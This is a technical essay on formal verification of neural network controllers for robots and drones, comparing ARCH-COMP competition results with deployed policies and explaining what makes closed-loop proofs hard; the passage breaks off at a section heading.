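# Is the gap between verifiable and deployed neural controllers closing?

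## What is compared and how a closing rate is calculated

A neural controller is a neural network that takes measurements of a physical system as input and outputs control actions, such as the thrust of a drone's rotors or the torque at a robot's knee. Engineers train the network, often in simulation, instead of writing a control law themselves. The result is a long formula with many fitted numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell from reading it how the machine will behave. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how the machine will behave.

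Researchers have such proofs for small systems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, list drones, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical uses of neural controllers, and report that the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of these applications. Verification tools improve over time, but the policies (the usual word for neural controllers trained for hardware) also change. Whether the gap is shrinking therefore depends on two growth rates, which mean little without fixed rules for what to count. The natural starting year is 2019, when ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition of verification tools, first included systems with neural controllers.

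### A cart that balances a pole

A standard example is a cart on a rail with a pole hinged on top. The controller moves the cart to keep the pole upright. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a 0.41-metre pole weighing 80 grams. The cart and pole together are the plant, the physical system under control. A proof represents the plant with equations of motion.

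The state of this plant at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The state dimension is therefore four. At each control step, which lasts 0.02 seconds, the network takes the current state as input and outputs an acceleration for the cart. The acceleration changes the motion of the cart and pole, and the resulting state becomes the network's next input. This cycle is the feedback loop.

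In the competition's version, the cart can start up to 0.1 metres from the middle of the rail and the pole up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from upright, and both velocities can vary within small ranges. This four-dimensional box of starting states is called the initial set. *POLAR-Express* (2023) gives two reasons for using a set instead of a single state: sensors measure the starting state imprecisely, and some systems can start from anywhere in a region.

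The specification is the property to prove, and the horizon is the length of time the proof must cover. For the cart-pole, the specification requires the position, angle and angular velocity all to stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10. The horizon is therefore 10 seconds, or 500 control steps.

A computer can simulate the system from a single starting state, but a proof has to cover every state in the initial set. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in at that time if it started in the initial set. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines these sets step by step, starting with the initial set at time zero and obtaining each later set by passing the previous one through the controller and plant once. Computing these sets exactly is intractable for a neural controller, so tools compute an overapproximation, a set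 that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger.

The size of the overestimate depends on the method. In an invented example, a plant has a single state x between −1 and 1, and its controller outputs u = −0.5x. The next state is x + u = 0.5x, so the exact reachable set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Bounding the controller and the plant separately means adding the range of x to the range of u, which is −0.5 to 0.5, to get −1.5 to 1.5. This range contains every reachable state, but it is three times too wide because adding the ranges does not account for u always acting against x. After a second step it is nine times too wide. Everett measured the effect on a plant with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons. Separate bounds gave a set with roughly 650,000 times the area of the smallest box around the simulated states. Analysing the network and plant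 together, and also cutting the initial set into 16 pieces, reduced the factor to about 35. Cutting up the initial set and verifying each piece separately is called splitting.

### What a proof guarantees and what testing does not

Closed-loop verification proves properties of the controller and plant together. Akinwande and colleagues define the usual specification in two parts: every trajectory that starts in the initial set must enter a goal region at some step within the horizon, and no trajectory may touch an unsafe region at any step. Verification tools compute an overapproximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach. If the overapproximation stays clear of the unsafe region, so does the exact reachable set, which proves safety. If it touches the unsafe region, the system may still be safe, because the overapproximation may be too wide. Tools therefore return one of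 three answers: verified, falsified (the tool found a violation) or unknown.

Open-loop verification concerns the network alone. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines it as showing that, for a given set of inputs, the network's outputs never fall in an unsafe set. For the cart-pole, an open-loop proof might show that the network always pushes right when the pole leans right by more than a certain angle. It would not show that the pole stays up, since that also depends on how hard the push is and how the pole responds.

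Closed-loop properties can also be proved without following trajectories, by using a certificate, which is a function of the state whose properties imply stability or safety. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives its conditions: it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else in a region around it, and smaller after each control step. A system with such a function settles at the target, somewhat like a system whose energy can only decrease.

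Testing gives weaker assurance than either kind of proof. An engineer can simulate the cart-pole from a thousand starting states and see the pole balance every time, but the initial set contains infinitely many others. As Everett notes, sampled trajectories can miss states the system can reach. A single bad run does, however, show that the specification fails, and the search for such runs is called falsification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, rate it as effective for finding bugs but weaker than verification as a guarantee. The developers of CORA, one of the tools in the competition, first simulate random runs, and when one violates the specification, they recompute it with reachability analysis to confirm that the violation is real.

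A closed-loop proof has limits too. It applies to equations of motion, which leave out details of a real cart such as a worn wheel or a loose cable. It also applies to an idealised network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network has rounding errors that depend on the precision and order of its operations. They built networks that detect and exploit these features of the computer they run on, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary controller is unlikely to contain such a deliberate trap, but "verified" in the literature on neural controllers still nearly always means that the proof holds for a mathematical model of the system.

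### What counts as verified

In this comparison, a system counts as verified only if it meets five conditions: the method is sound, the controller is the original one, and the proof covers the full initial set, covers the stated horizon, and shows that the property holds. The competition's results include cases that fail most of these conditions.

A sound method never reports a proof of something false, so two cart-pole results with only statistical guarantees do not count. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists the cart-pole as verified on its full initial set by the tool GoTube in about 40 seconds, but GoTube's result holds at a confidence level of 90% and is not a proof. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) also gives a statistical guarantee, for another cart-pole controller.

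The condition on the controller excludes substitutes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trained new networks "inspired by" those of the competition, with 0.5, 1 and 2 times as many neurons. A proof about one of these networks is valid but does not verify the competition's controller. Likewise, a proof about a compressed copy of a deployed policy does not verify the policy itself. Changing the timing of the loop is also a substitution. The tool immrax treats the network as if it acted continuously instead of once per control step. On the single-pendulum problem in 2026, the three other tools verified the specification with the original timing, while immrax's developers found a violation with continuous timing.

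Shrinking the initial set can make a problem far easier than the change in width suggests, because the reductions in each dimension multiply. In 2026 CORA verified the cart-pole after its developers had reduced the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. The developers of JuliaReach, another tool, could prove the competition's quadrotor problem only after narrowing six starting ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. Splitting the initial set, by contrast, is legitimate because the pieces together cover the whole set. CROWN-Reach verified the same quadrotor in just under an hour by cutting the full initial set into 1,024 pieces and proving each one.

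The proof must also use the horizon stated in the specification, for a similar reason. If the specification is about seconds 8 to 10 of the cart-pole's motion, a proof that covers only the first five seconds doesn't address it. A Lyapunov certificate has no horizon to shorten. It counts as a proof of stability in the region it covers, but not as a proof that the system meets a deadline.

Falsified systems do not count either, because finding one trajectory that violates the requirements is a much smaller task than proving that none exists. In 2026, three tools each found a violation within seven seconds in the competition's airplane problem, which has twelve state variables. JuliaReach needed only a single starting point, from which the airplane left its permitted region within seven control steps.

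Under these conditions, none of the four tools in the 2026 competition verified the cart-pole. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", and CORA's proof covers only the reduced initial set. Sasaki and colleagues list no cart-pole result for the other two tools. They suspect that the cart-pole is hard to verify because its control steps are so frequent, and each step can add to the overapproximation.

### What counts as deployed

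A policy counts as deployed if it ran on physical hardware and its size is public. *FPGA Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (Paluch, Bolli and colleagues, 2024) provides an example that is easy to compare with the competition's. Its network runs on an inexpensive programmable chip, controls a real cart and pole a thousand times per second, and can swing the pole up from hanging in about 2.5 seconds. The network has seven inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and one output. Each neuron has one parameter per input plus one more, so the total is 8 × 32 + 33 × 32 + 33 = 1,345, which matches the published figure.

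The standard for deployed systems is lower than the one for verified systems. A laboratory demonstration counts even if nobody has shown that the policy is safe, but a policy that has run only in simulation does not, however large the network. Commercial robots whose makers keep the network's size private are also excluded, so the deployed series may understate what is in use. The strict conditions for verified systems lower the verified series. Both effects change the measured gap in any one year. They distort its trend less, provided that the same rules apply to every year and that companies do not become much more or less secretive.

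### The gap and its growth

Let V(t) be the size of the largest system that anyone had verified by year t, and D(t) the size of the largest policy that anyone had deployed by then. Size can mean parameters, state variables or something else, as long as both quantities use the same measure. The gap is the ratio

R(t) = D(t) / V(t).

If a quantity has the value x₁ in year t₁ and x₂ in year t₂, its yearly logarithmic growth is

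g = ln(x₂ / x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The logarithm makes periods of different length comparable, and it turns the ratio into a subtraction. Since ln R = ln D − ln V, the gap grows at the rate g_D − g_V. The closing rate is the same quantity with the opposite sign:

closing rate = g_V − g_D.

The closing rate is positive when verified size grows faster than deployed size, which narrows the gap. The gap is stable when the rate is zero and widens when it is negative.

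Suppose, for illustration, that the largest verified network has 1,000 parameters and the largest deployed one has 100,000, so the gap is 100. Verified size doubles every four years, which gives g_V = ln 2 / 4 ≈ 0.17. Deployed size doubles every two years, which gives g_D = ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35. The closing rate is about −0.17 per year, so the gap doubles every four years even though verified size grows steadily. The lower half of the table swaps the two growth rates.

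| Invented case | Year | Verified | Deployed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed size grows faster | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 99,000 |
| | 4 | 2,000 | 400,000 | 200 | 398,000 |
| | 8 | 4,000 | 1,600,000 | 400 | 1,596,000 |
| Verified size grows faster | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 99,000 |
| | 4 | 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 196,000 |
| | 8 | 16,000 | 400,000 | 25 | 384,000 |

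With the rates swapped, the ratio falls from 100 to 25 in eight years while the absolute difference almost quadruples. The ratio is the better guide to whether verification is catching up. The difference alone would suggest that verification was falling behind, but at constant rates a falling ratio eventually reaches 1, when the largest verified system is as large as the largest deployed one. In the swapped case that takes about 27 years from the start.

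A growth rate computed from two end points is sensitive to errors in either one. Over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, a factor-of-two error in one end value shifts the rate by ln 2 / 7, or about 0.1 per year. A closing rate of 0.05 per year from such data would be hard to tell from zero.

V and D are also records, so a single system can raise either one. If one team puts an unusually large network on one robot, D rises permanently, even if most laboratories keep using small networks. The 1,345-parameter network of Paluch and colleagues would never have set a record, but an engineer who has to certify a cart-pole controller cares about networks of that size. The gap between the largest systems can therefore widen in years when more ordinary controllers become possible to verify.

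## How network size, state dimension, nonlinearity and horizon affect a proof

Estimating how fast the gap is closing requires a measure of size, ideally one that rises with the difficulty of the proof. Parameters are easy to count, but their number does not reliably track that difficulty. In the 2026 competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify one navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify another with the same number of neurons and parameters, and the same plant, initial set and specification. Following a proof through a single control step helps explain why the times differ so much.

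### One control step of a proof

A tool begins each control step with a set that contains every state the system could be in. It first bounds the network's output over this set. A typical controller alternates between weighted sums, which are easy to bound, and a simple nonlinear function at each neuron. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input has the same sign over the whole set, ReLU is linear there and the tool loses no accuracy.

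If the input can have either sign, the neuron is undecided (called "unstable" in the literature), and the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. For inputs from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line rises from 0 at input l to u at input u. At an input of zero, the gap between this line and the true output is −lu/(u − l), or 0.5 when the inputs range from −1 to 1. If the tool splits the input range at zero, the bounds become exact on both halves, which is one reason splitting works. Combining the lines from all layers gives an upper and a lower bound on the control action, each a linear function of the state.

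Next, the tool propagates the set through the plant's equations. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a common scheme that holds the action fixed for the control interval and integrates the equations of motion in several smaller steps. For each step, the tool computes a set that encloses all the motion within it, so a violation between two control updates cannot go undetected.

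The tool then must store the result as a standard shape. A box requires the least computation. A zonotope, defined by a centre and a list of directions in which the set extends, can be slanted and so fits more closely. It requires more computation because every neuron can add a direction to the list. The stored set becomes the starting set for the next control step, and the procedure repeats until the end of the horizon.

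The shape a tool uses to store reachable sets can be enough to make a proof fail. Suppose the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without enlarging it. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. A tool that stores sets as upright boxes therefore doubles the area at every step and overestimates it by a factor of 1,024 after ten steps. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares the tool NNV with a method that avoids storing shapes by computing a value at each point of a fixed grid. NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as conservative as those of the grid method, and the ratio grew as errors accumulated.

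A tool can reduce this loss by storing sets less often. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes "concrete" analysis, which stores a set after every step, from "symbolic" analysis, which treats several steps as one function and tracks how later states depend on earlier ones. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured the benefit on a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera. They divided the state space into a grid and started from one cell. After two steps, an earlier method counted 55 cells as reachable. Keeping the link between state and action within each step reduced the number to 40, and analysing both steps together reduced it to 25. But each step adds another copy of the network to the function, and on a second system, an emergency brake, they found it impractical to analyse more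 than three steps at a time.

The total cost of a proof is roughly

time ≈ number of pieces × number of control steps × time per step.

The network and the plant determine the time per step, and the horizon determines the number of steps. All three affect how many pieces the tool must cut the initial set into before the overapproximation of every piece satisfies the specification. The number of pieces is usually the factor that grows exponentially.

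Theoretical results give little hope of a formula that predicts verification time from size. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) cites earlier results that verifying a network's input-output behaviour is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Feedback makes the problem harder. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable even for trivial plants and ReLU networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. This means no algorithm can decide reachability correctly for all such systems over an unbounded horizon. A finite horizon makes the problem decidable for simple plants, but small systems can still be very hard to verify.

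### Neurons and parameters

Neurons and parameters can rank two networks in opposite orders. Two competition problems show this. Unicycle is a simple car described by its position, heading and speed. TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a swinging weight inside it. The Unicycle controller has four inputs, one layer of 500 neurons and two outputs. Each neuron or output has one parameter per input plus one more, so the total is

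5 × 500 + 501 × 2 = 3,502.

The largest TORA controller has four inputs, three layers of 100 neurons and one output:

5 × 100 + 101 × 100 + 101 × 100 + 101 = 20,801.

Unicycle's network has 1.7 times as many neurons as TORA's, but TORA's has 5.9 times as many parameters. Most of TORA's parameters are weights between hidden layers, which a network with one hidden layer doesn't have. If TORA's 300 neurons were all in one layer, the network would have only 1,801 parameters.

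The number of parameters determines how many multiplications a tool performs to pass a set through the network once. Even with zonotopes, this work grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The bounds can lose accuracy at the neurons, so a tool may have to consider separate cases there. The number of cases can grow exponentially, because k undecided neurons allow up to 2^k combinations.

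Neither count predicted the times in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA took 8.0 seconds on Unicycle and 9.0 on TORA, JuliaReach took 7.1 and 66, and CROWN-Reach took 10.5 and 2.9. TORA was therefore slower than Unicycle for CORA and JuliaReach, but faster for CROWN-Reach. The comparison is not controlled, since the plants differ and Unicycle runs for 50 control steps against TORA's 20.

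Even in a large network, most neurons may never be undecided. Akinwande and colleagues found only 7 undecided neurons among Unicycle's 500 in their first pass over the horizon, which leaves at most 128 combinations of neuron states to check instead of more than 10^150. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can tighten a loose bound either by splitting a neuron or by refining its approximation of the plant. It never split a neuron on the competition's problems, because most of the relevant error came from approximating the plant.

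Network size is most misleading when the plant is very simple. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit of closed-loop verification at a few hundred neurons. Yet Cai and colleagues analysed an emergency brake whose image generator and controller together contain 22 convolutional layers and 2 attention layers. They could do so because the plant is linear and has only two state variables, distance to an obstacle and speed. A ranking by network size would put this system far ahead of the competition's quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and a controller with 192 neurons.

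Some proofs do not depend on the network's size, as a later result on the same brake shows. Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 10,000 cells and, for a convolutional controller, left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues later proved 1,116 of these safe. For 1,105 of them, they only had to show that drag alone would stop the car in time, even if the controller never braked. These 1,105 proofs hold for a network of any size, provided its output stays in the permitted range.

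### State dimension

State dimension increases the computation a proof requires mainly through splitting. If a tool cuts each of n axes into p pieces, it must solve pⁿ subproblems. With ten pieces per axis, a system with four state variables has 10,000 subproblems and one with twelve has a trillion. The number of cells grows the same way in methods that cover the whole state space with a grid. The grid in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* has 128 intervals per axis, which gives 16,384 cells for an aircraft with two state variables. The same resolution would require about 268 million cells in four dimensions and about 2 × 10^25 in twelve.

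In practice, tools split only some of the axes. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces (8 × 8 × 8 × 2) for the quadrotor. It split each of the three position ranges into eight and one velocity range into two, and left the other two velocity ranges whole. Splitting all six axes that vary at the start into eight would have made 262,144 pieces, and at the same speed the proof would have taken about ten days instead of one hour. Splitting all twelve axes into eight would have taken more than 7,000 years.

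Only six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables, those for position and velocity, vary at the start, so CROWN-Reach had to search fewer than twelve dimensions. The angles and rotation rates all start at exactly zero. The number of variables that vary at the start is a better guide to how much computation splitting requires, although the other six soon vary too and add computation to each step. The shape of the stored sets also matters. CORA, which uses a more flexible relative of the zonotope, verified the same quadrotor in 33 seconds.

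A system with more state variables can be easier to verify. The competition's attitude-control problem, a rotating rigid body, has six state variables, and three tools verified it within eight seconds. The double pendulum has four. For one of its two controllers, CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took almost 14 minutes, and CORA returned "unknown". A likely reason is the pendulum's larger initial set, in which each state variable has a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.01 for the rigid body.

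### Horizon and control frequency

A simple model shows how the horizon affects a proof. Let w(k) be the width of the computed set after k control steps, and suppose that

w(k + 1) = a·w(k) + e.

Here a is the factor by which one step stretches or shrinks the set, and e is the width that the tool's approximations add in each step. For a different from 1, the solution is

w(k) = aᵏ·w(0) + e·(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1).

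The table uses a starting width of 0.1 and e = 0.001. The quadrotor's horizon is 50 steps and the cart-pole's is 500.

| Factor a | Width after 50 steps | Width after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 1.02 | 0.35 | 2,993 |

After 50 steps, a good tool might handle any of the three cases. After 500 steps, whether a is two per cent below or above 1 determines whether the set is useful. If a is below 1, the width levels off at e/(1 − a) and a longer horizon only adds computing time, but if a is above 1, the width grows exponentially.

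The factor a depends on the tool as well as the system. In the earlier example of a plant with one state variable, the true set halved in width at each step (a = 0.5), but a tool that bounded the controller and plant separately computed a set that widened by half each time (a = 1.5). A tool that does not track how the action depends on the state can therefore fail to verify a stable controller.

A horizon in seconds doesn't show how many steps a proof must cover, because that also depends on how often the controller acts. Docking, a competition problem in which one spacecraft approaches another, runs for 40 seconds at one control step per second, or 40 steps. The cart-pole runs for only 10 seconds but takes 500 steps. A controller that acts a thousand times per second, like the one that Paluch and colleagues ran on a real cart-pole, would take 10,000 steps in the same 10 seconds.

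In principle, more frequent control need not make a proof harder. If each step is half as long, the system moves half as far, and a lies closer to 1. The difficulty comes from errors that do not shrink with the step, as in the emergency brake of Cai and colleagues with its convolutional controller. Their grid cells are 0.6 metres long. A car in the farthest and slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but this is enough to touch the next cell, and the method then treats all of that cell as reachable. The computed set therefore advances 0.6 metres per step and reaches the obstacle after about 100 steps, or five seconds. A real car travelling at the starting cell's top speed of 0.3 metres per second would need 200 seconds to cover the distance without braking. With one-step analysis, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe for this controller,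 though they proved 390 of the 10,000 safe for the one with attention layers.

They then slowed the convolutional controller down. Three-step analysis left 38.7% of cells undetermined at 20 control steps per second, 7.4% at 10 and 3.5% at 5. Braking got slightly worse, with simulation showing 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 steps per second and 4.4% more at 5. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reports the same pattern for a taxiing aircraft. A standard method could verify 90% of the state space at one control step per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. Engineers usually prefer frequent control because it reacts faster, but in both examples it made verification harder.

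The number of steps can also greatly understate what a proof covers. Sometimes the computed set shrinks until it no longer changes from one step to the next, and the proof then covers all later times. Cai and colleagues obtained this result for their aircraft after 22 to 26 seconds, depending on the method.

### Nonlinearity in the controller and the plant

The network affects the factor a through its sensitivity, which is often measured by the Lipschitz constant L. This is the smallest number such that the outputs for any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. States in a set of width w therefore produce actions that differ by at most L·w. Suppose that the action changes a state variable directly and each control step lasts 0.2 seconds. A tool that bounds controller and plant separately may then compute a set that grows by a factor of up to 1 + 0.2L per step,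 whatever the size of the network. Over 30 steps, the set can grow by a factor of 237 if L = 1, but only 1.8 if L = 0.1.

The two navigation controllers differ in just this respect. Both steer a simple robot around an obstacle to a goal region in 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. Both have four inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and two outputs, for a total of 4,610 parameters. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good behaviour in simulation. They trained the other to be robust, using the method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024). This method passes a small set of states through the network instead of a single state, and penalises the network when the resulting set of actions is wide.

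| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 412 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 135 s, 640 pieces | verified in 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified in 7.6 s |

The robust controller was 181 times faster to verify with CORA and 6 times faster with CROWN-Reach. CORA's developers report that they could verify the standard controller only by splitting the initial set repeatedly. This is the clearest evidence that network size alone does not determine difficulty, because the two controllers differ only in their parameter values. It is a single example, however. The developers of the training method also develop CORA, but the other tools, which work differently, show the same ordering.

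Robust training can make a drone slower to reach its goal. When Wendl and colleagues tested controllers on a drone that moves only up and down, the most robust one took the longest. How easy a controller is to verify therefore depends partly on how developers choose to design it, and those who need the fastest possible drone may not choose robust training.

Sensitivity is hard to report as a number. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and one steep region of the state space that the system never visits could determine its value. The number of undecided neurons is easier to obtain, but a wider input set leaves more neurons undecided, so the same network can have different counts in two proofs.

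The plant adds its own nonlinearity. A tool has to approximate functions such as sine and cosine, as well as products of state variables, and some functions make it fail. When Cai and colleagues added their aircraft's steering equation to the network as an extra layer, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed. The equation contains a tangent, which is infinite at 90 degrees, and the verifier's first rough estimate of the range of steering angles extended past that point. The team had to switch to a slower method that analyses the network exactly and works only for networks of moderate size.

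The tools cannot handle some other plants at all. Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They could test it against attacks but could not verify it, because existing tools do not support the simulator's complex dynamics. Hopper does not appear in any table of verified systems, so a series based on network size or state dimension does not show this barrier.

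The form of the equations can also affect whether a proof succeeds. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the competition's continuous-time equations with a discrete-time version that advances one control step at a time. No tool in their comparison, including CLIPPER, could verify the discrete-time quadrotor, although CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the continuous-time version in the 2026 competition.

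### The size of the initial set

The model of the growing set assumed that each step adds a fixed error e. With a nonlinear plant, the error also depends on the width of the set, because a straight line fits a curve worse over a longer stretch. For smooth functions, the error grows roughly with the square of the width:

w(k + 1) = a·w(k) + c·w(k)².

The constant c measures how strongly the system curves. If a is below 1, this model has a threshold width of w = (1 − a)/c, below which sets shrink and above which they grow without limit. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2. A set that starts 0.15 wide shrinks to 0.06 in 20 steps, while one that starts 0.25 wide grows to about 20. Cutting the wider set in half gives two pieces of width 0.125, both of which shrink. Splitting can therefore turn a hopeless proof into an easy one. A modest reduction of the initial set can also make the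 proof easy, but it doesn't prove the original claim.

Any measure of what a tool has proved should include the size of the initial set. If the set is a single point, the proof is little more than a careful simulation, which is feasible even for a very large network.

Comparing the volumes of initial sets is meaningful only between proofs about the same plant, such as those for a full and a reduced initial set. Volume depends on which dimensions are counted. The quadrotor's initial set has zero volume in twelve dimensions, because six of its state variables start at fixed values, but in the six that vary its volume is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Volume also depends on units, so changing one position from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100. For different plants, the width of each variable's range is more informative, ideally given next to the range in which the machine is meant to operate.

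### Two small systems that remain hard

The cart-pole and docking problems have only four state variables each, but in 2026 no tool verified either on its full initial set. The cart-pole problem has many control steps and a strict specification. The cart can start anywhere in a range 0.2 metres wide and must end up in one 0.002 metres wide. In the first model above, the width levels off at e/(1 − a). With a = 0.98, the approximation error would have to stay below 0.00004 per step to meet the specification, while the first sets are thousands of times wider than that. CORA succeeded when the initial set was reduced to 40% in each direction, as one would expect near a threshold like the second model's.

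Docking looks even easier. The plant's equations are linear, and there are only 40 control steps. The controller has two layers of 256 neurons, or 67,586 parameters, which makes it the largest network among the competition problems described here. The specification is a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres per second and metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification, the only one of its kind in the competition. The limit combines all four state variables through square roots, so a tool cannot check it one variable at a time.

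Another cause may be that some trajectories start very close to the speed limit. The closest starting point is 70 metres away in both directions, a distance of 99 metres, where the limit is 0.403 metres per second. The fastest permitted starting velocity is 0.28 metres per second in both directions, a speed of 0.396. Some trajectories therefore start within two per cent of the limit, and almost any overestimate makes the computed set cross it. JuliaReach could prove the property after its developers halved the velocity ranges, which lowered the top starting speed to less than half the limit. However, CORA's developers report that their computed set "explodes over time" while the simulations look stable, so tight margins and growing sets probably both contribute.

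### Measures to report together

The table compares the systems that the competition describes in enough detail. Neuron counts exclude inputs and outputs, and the last column gives the fastest proof by any tool in 2026 for the full initial set.

| System | Neurons | Parameters | State variables (varying at start) | Control steps | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, robust | 128 | 4,610 | 4 (2) | 30 | 2.3 s |
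| TORA, largest controller | 300 | 20,801 | 4 (4) | 20 | 2.9 s |
| Attitude control | 192 | 8,963 | 6 (6) | 30 | 3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 500 | 3,502 | 4 (4) | 50 | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 9,347 | 12 (6) | 50 | 33 s |
| Navigation, standard | 128 | 4,610 | 4 (2) | 30 | 135 s |
| Docking | 512 | 67,586 | 4 (4) | 40 | none |

None of the other columns ranks the systems in the same order as the last column. The largest network is the only one that nobody has verified, but the second largest took less than three seconds to verify.

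Computing time cannot serve as the common measure either. Wendl and colleagues verified their robust navigation controller in 2 seconds with CORA and in 1,903 seconds with NNV, so the choice of tool alone can change the time almost a thousandfold. A deployed policy that nobody has tried to verify also has no verification time to compare.

A useful description of a verified system therefore includes:

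- the number of neurons and the number of parameters
- the number of state variables, and how many of them vary at the start
- the width of each range in the initial set, and the number of pieces
- the horizon in seconds and in control steps
- the form of the plant's equations and of the specification, including how close the system comes to violating it
- some indication of the controller's sensitivity, such as the number of undecided neurons

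A single measure of progress would hide trade-offs between these quantities. Cai and colleagues could analyse a network with attention layers because the plant had only two state variables. JuliaReach could handle all twelve state variables of the quadrotor once its developers had narrowed the initial set almost to a point. Each result would look like progress on one measure, but neither shows that a tool could handle a large network, a complex plant and a wide initial set together, which a proof about a real robot would require.

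Only part of the list is available for deployed policies. Developers often publish the network's architecture and control frequency, and the state dimension follows from the robot's design. But developers seldom define an initial set, and a robot that works all day has no natural horizon. A numerical gap can therefore be calculated for neurons, parameters, state dimension and control frequency. The remaining items show whether two verified systems with similar numbers are comparable.

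## The yearly competition from 2019 to 2026

ARCH-COMP has published closed-loop results every year since 2019, so it is the obvious place to measure how the size of verified controllers has grown. The organisers publish a list of problems, each with a plant, a trained controller, an initial set and a specification, and tool developers try to prove or disprove as many as they can. Entry is voluntary, and the organisers do not rank the tools. The results show only what a few teams managed on a fixed list, not whether their tools could handle larger problems.

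### The problems and the tools

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first edition, in which three tools attempted five problems. On average, those tools verified fewer than two problems each, according to *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). The list had grown to twelve problems by 2024, and the organisers have deliberately kept it stable since.

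| Year | Tools | Problems | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig | 5 | first edition |
| 2020 | NNV, OVERT, ReachNN*, VenMAS | 7 | two problems dropped; collision avoidance, two pendulums and an airplane added |
| 2021 | JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig | 7 | none |
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 | attitude control, quadrotor and docking added |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 | all tools run on the same hardware |
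| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | two problems added, including a new cart-pole; three specifications modified |

The 2026 entrants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. None of them took part in 2019, so any growth between those two years is measured across different tools.

In the 2019 cart-pole problem, unlike the current one, the controller always pushed with full force, either left or right. When a computed set contains states that lead to different pushes, a tool has to follow both, and the number of possible sequences can double at every step. Verisig's developers completed the analysis for the first half second. They used a network they had retrained and about 1% of the volume of the initial set, cut into 100 pieces. Each piece took 947 seconds on average, for a total of 26 hours of computing. The organisers dropped the problem the next year.

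Other problems kept their names while their specifications changed. In 2019, TORA had to stay within ±1 in three variables. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, widened the limit to ±2 and applied it to all four. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues modified three specifications in 2024, probably including those of the single and double pendulum. In 2023, CORA, JuliaReach and NNV each found violations in both pendulum problems. In 2026, three tools verified the single pendulum, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified one of the double pendulum's two controllers. A property with a real violation cannot become provable unless the problem changes. The relaxed specifications gave the tools more to do, since the tools now needed proofs instead of counterexamples, but the change makes counts of "verified" problems before and after 2024 hard to compare.

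### Network size

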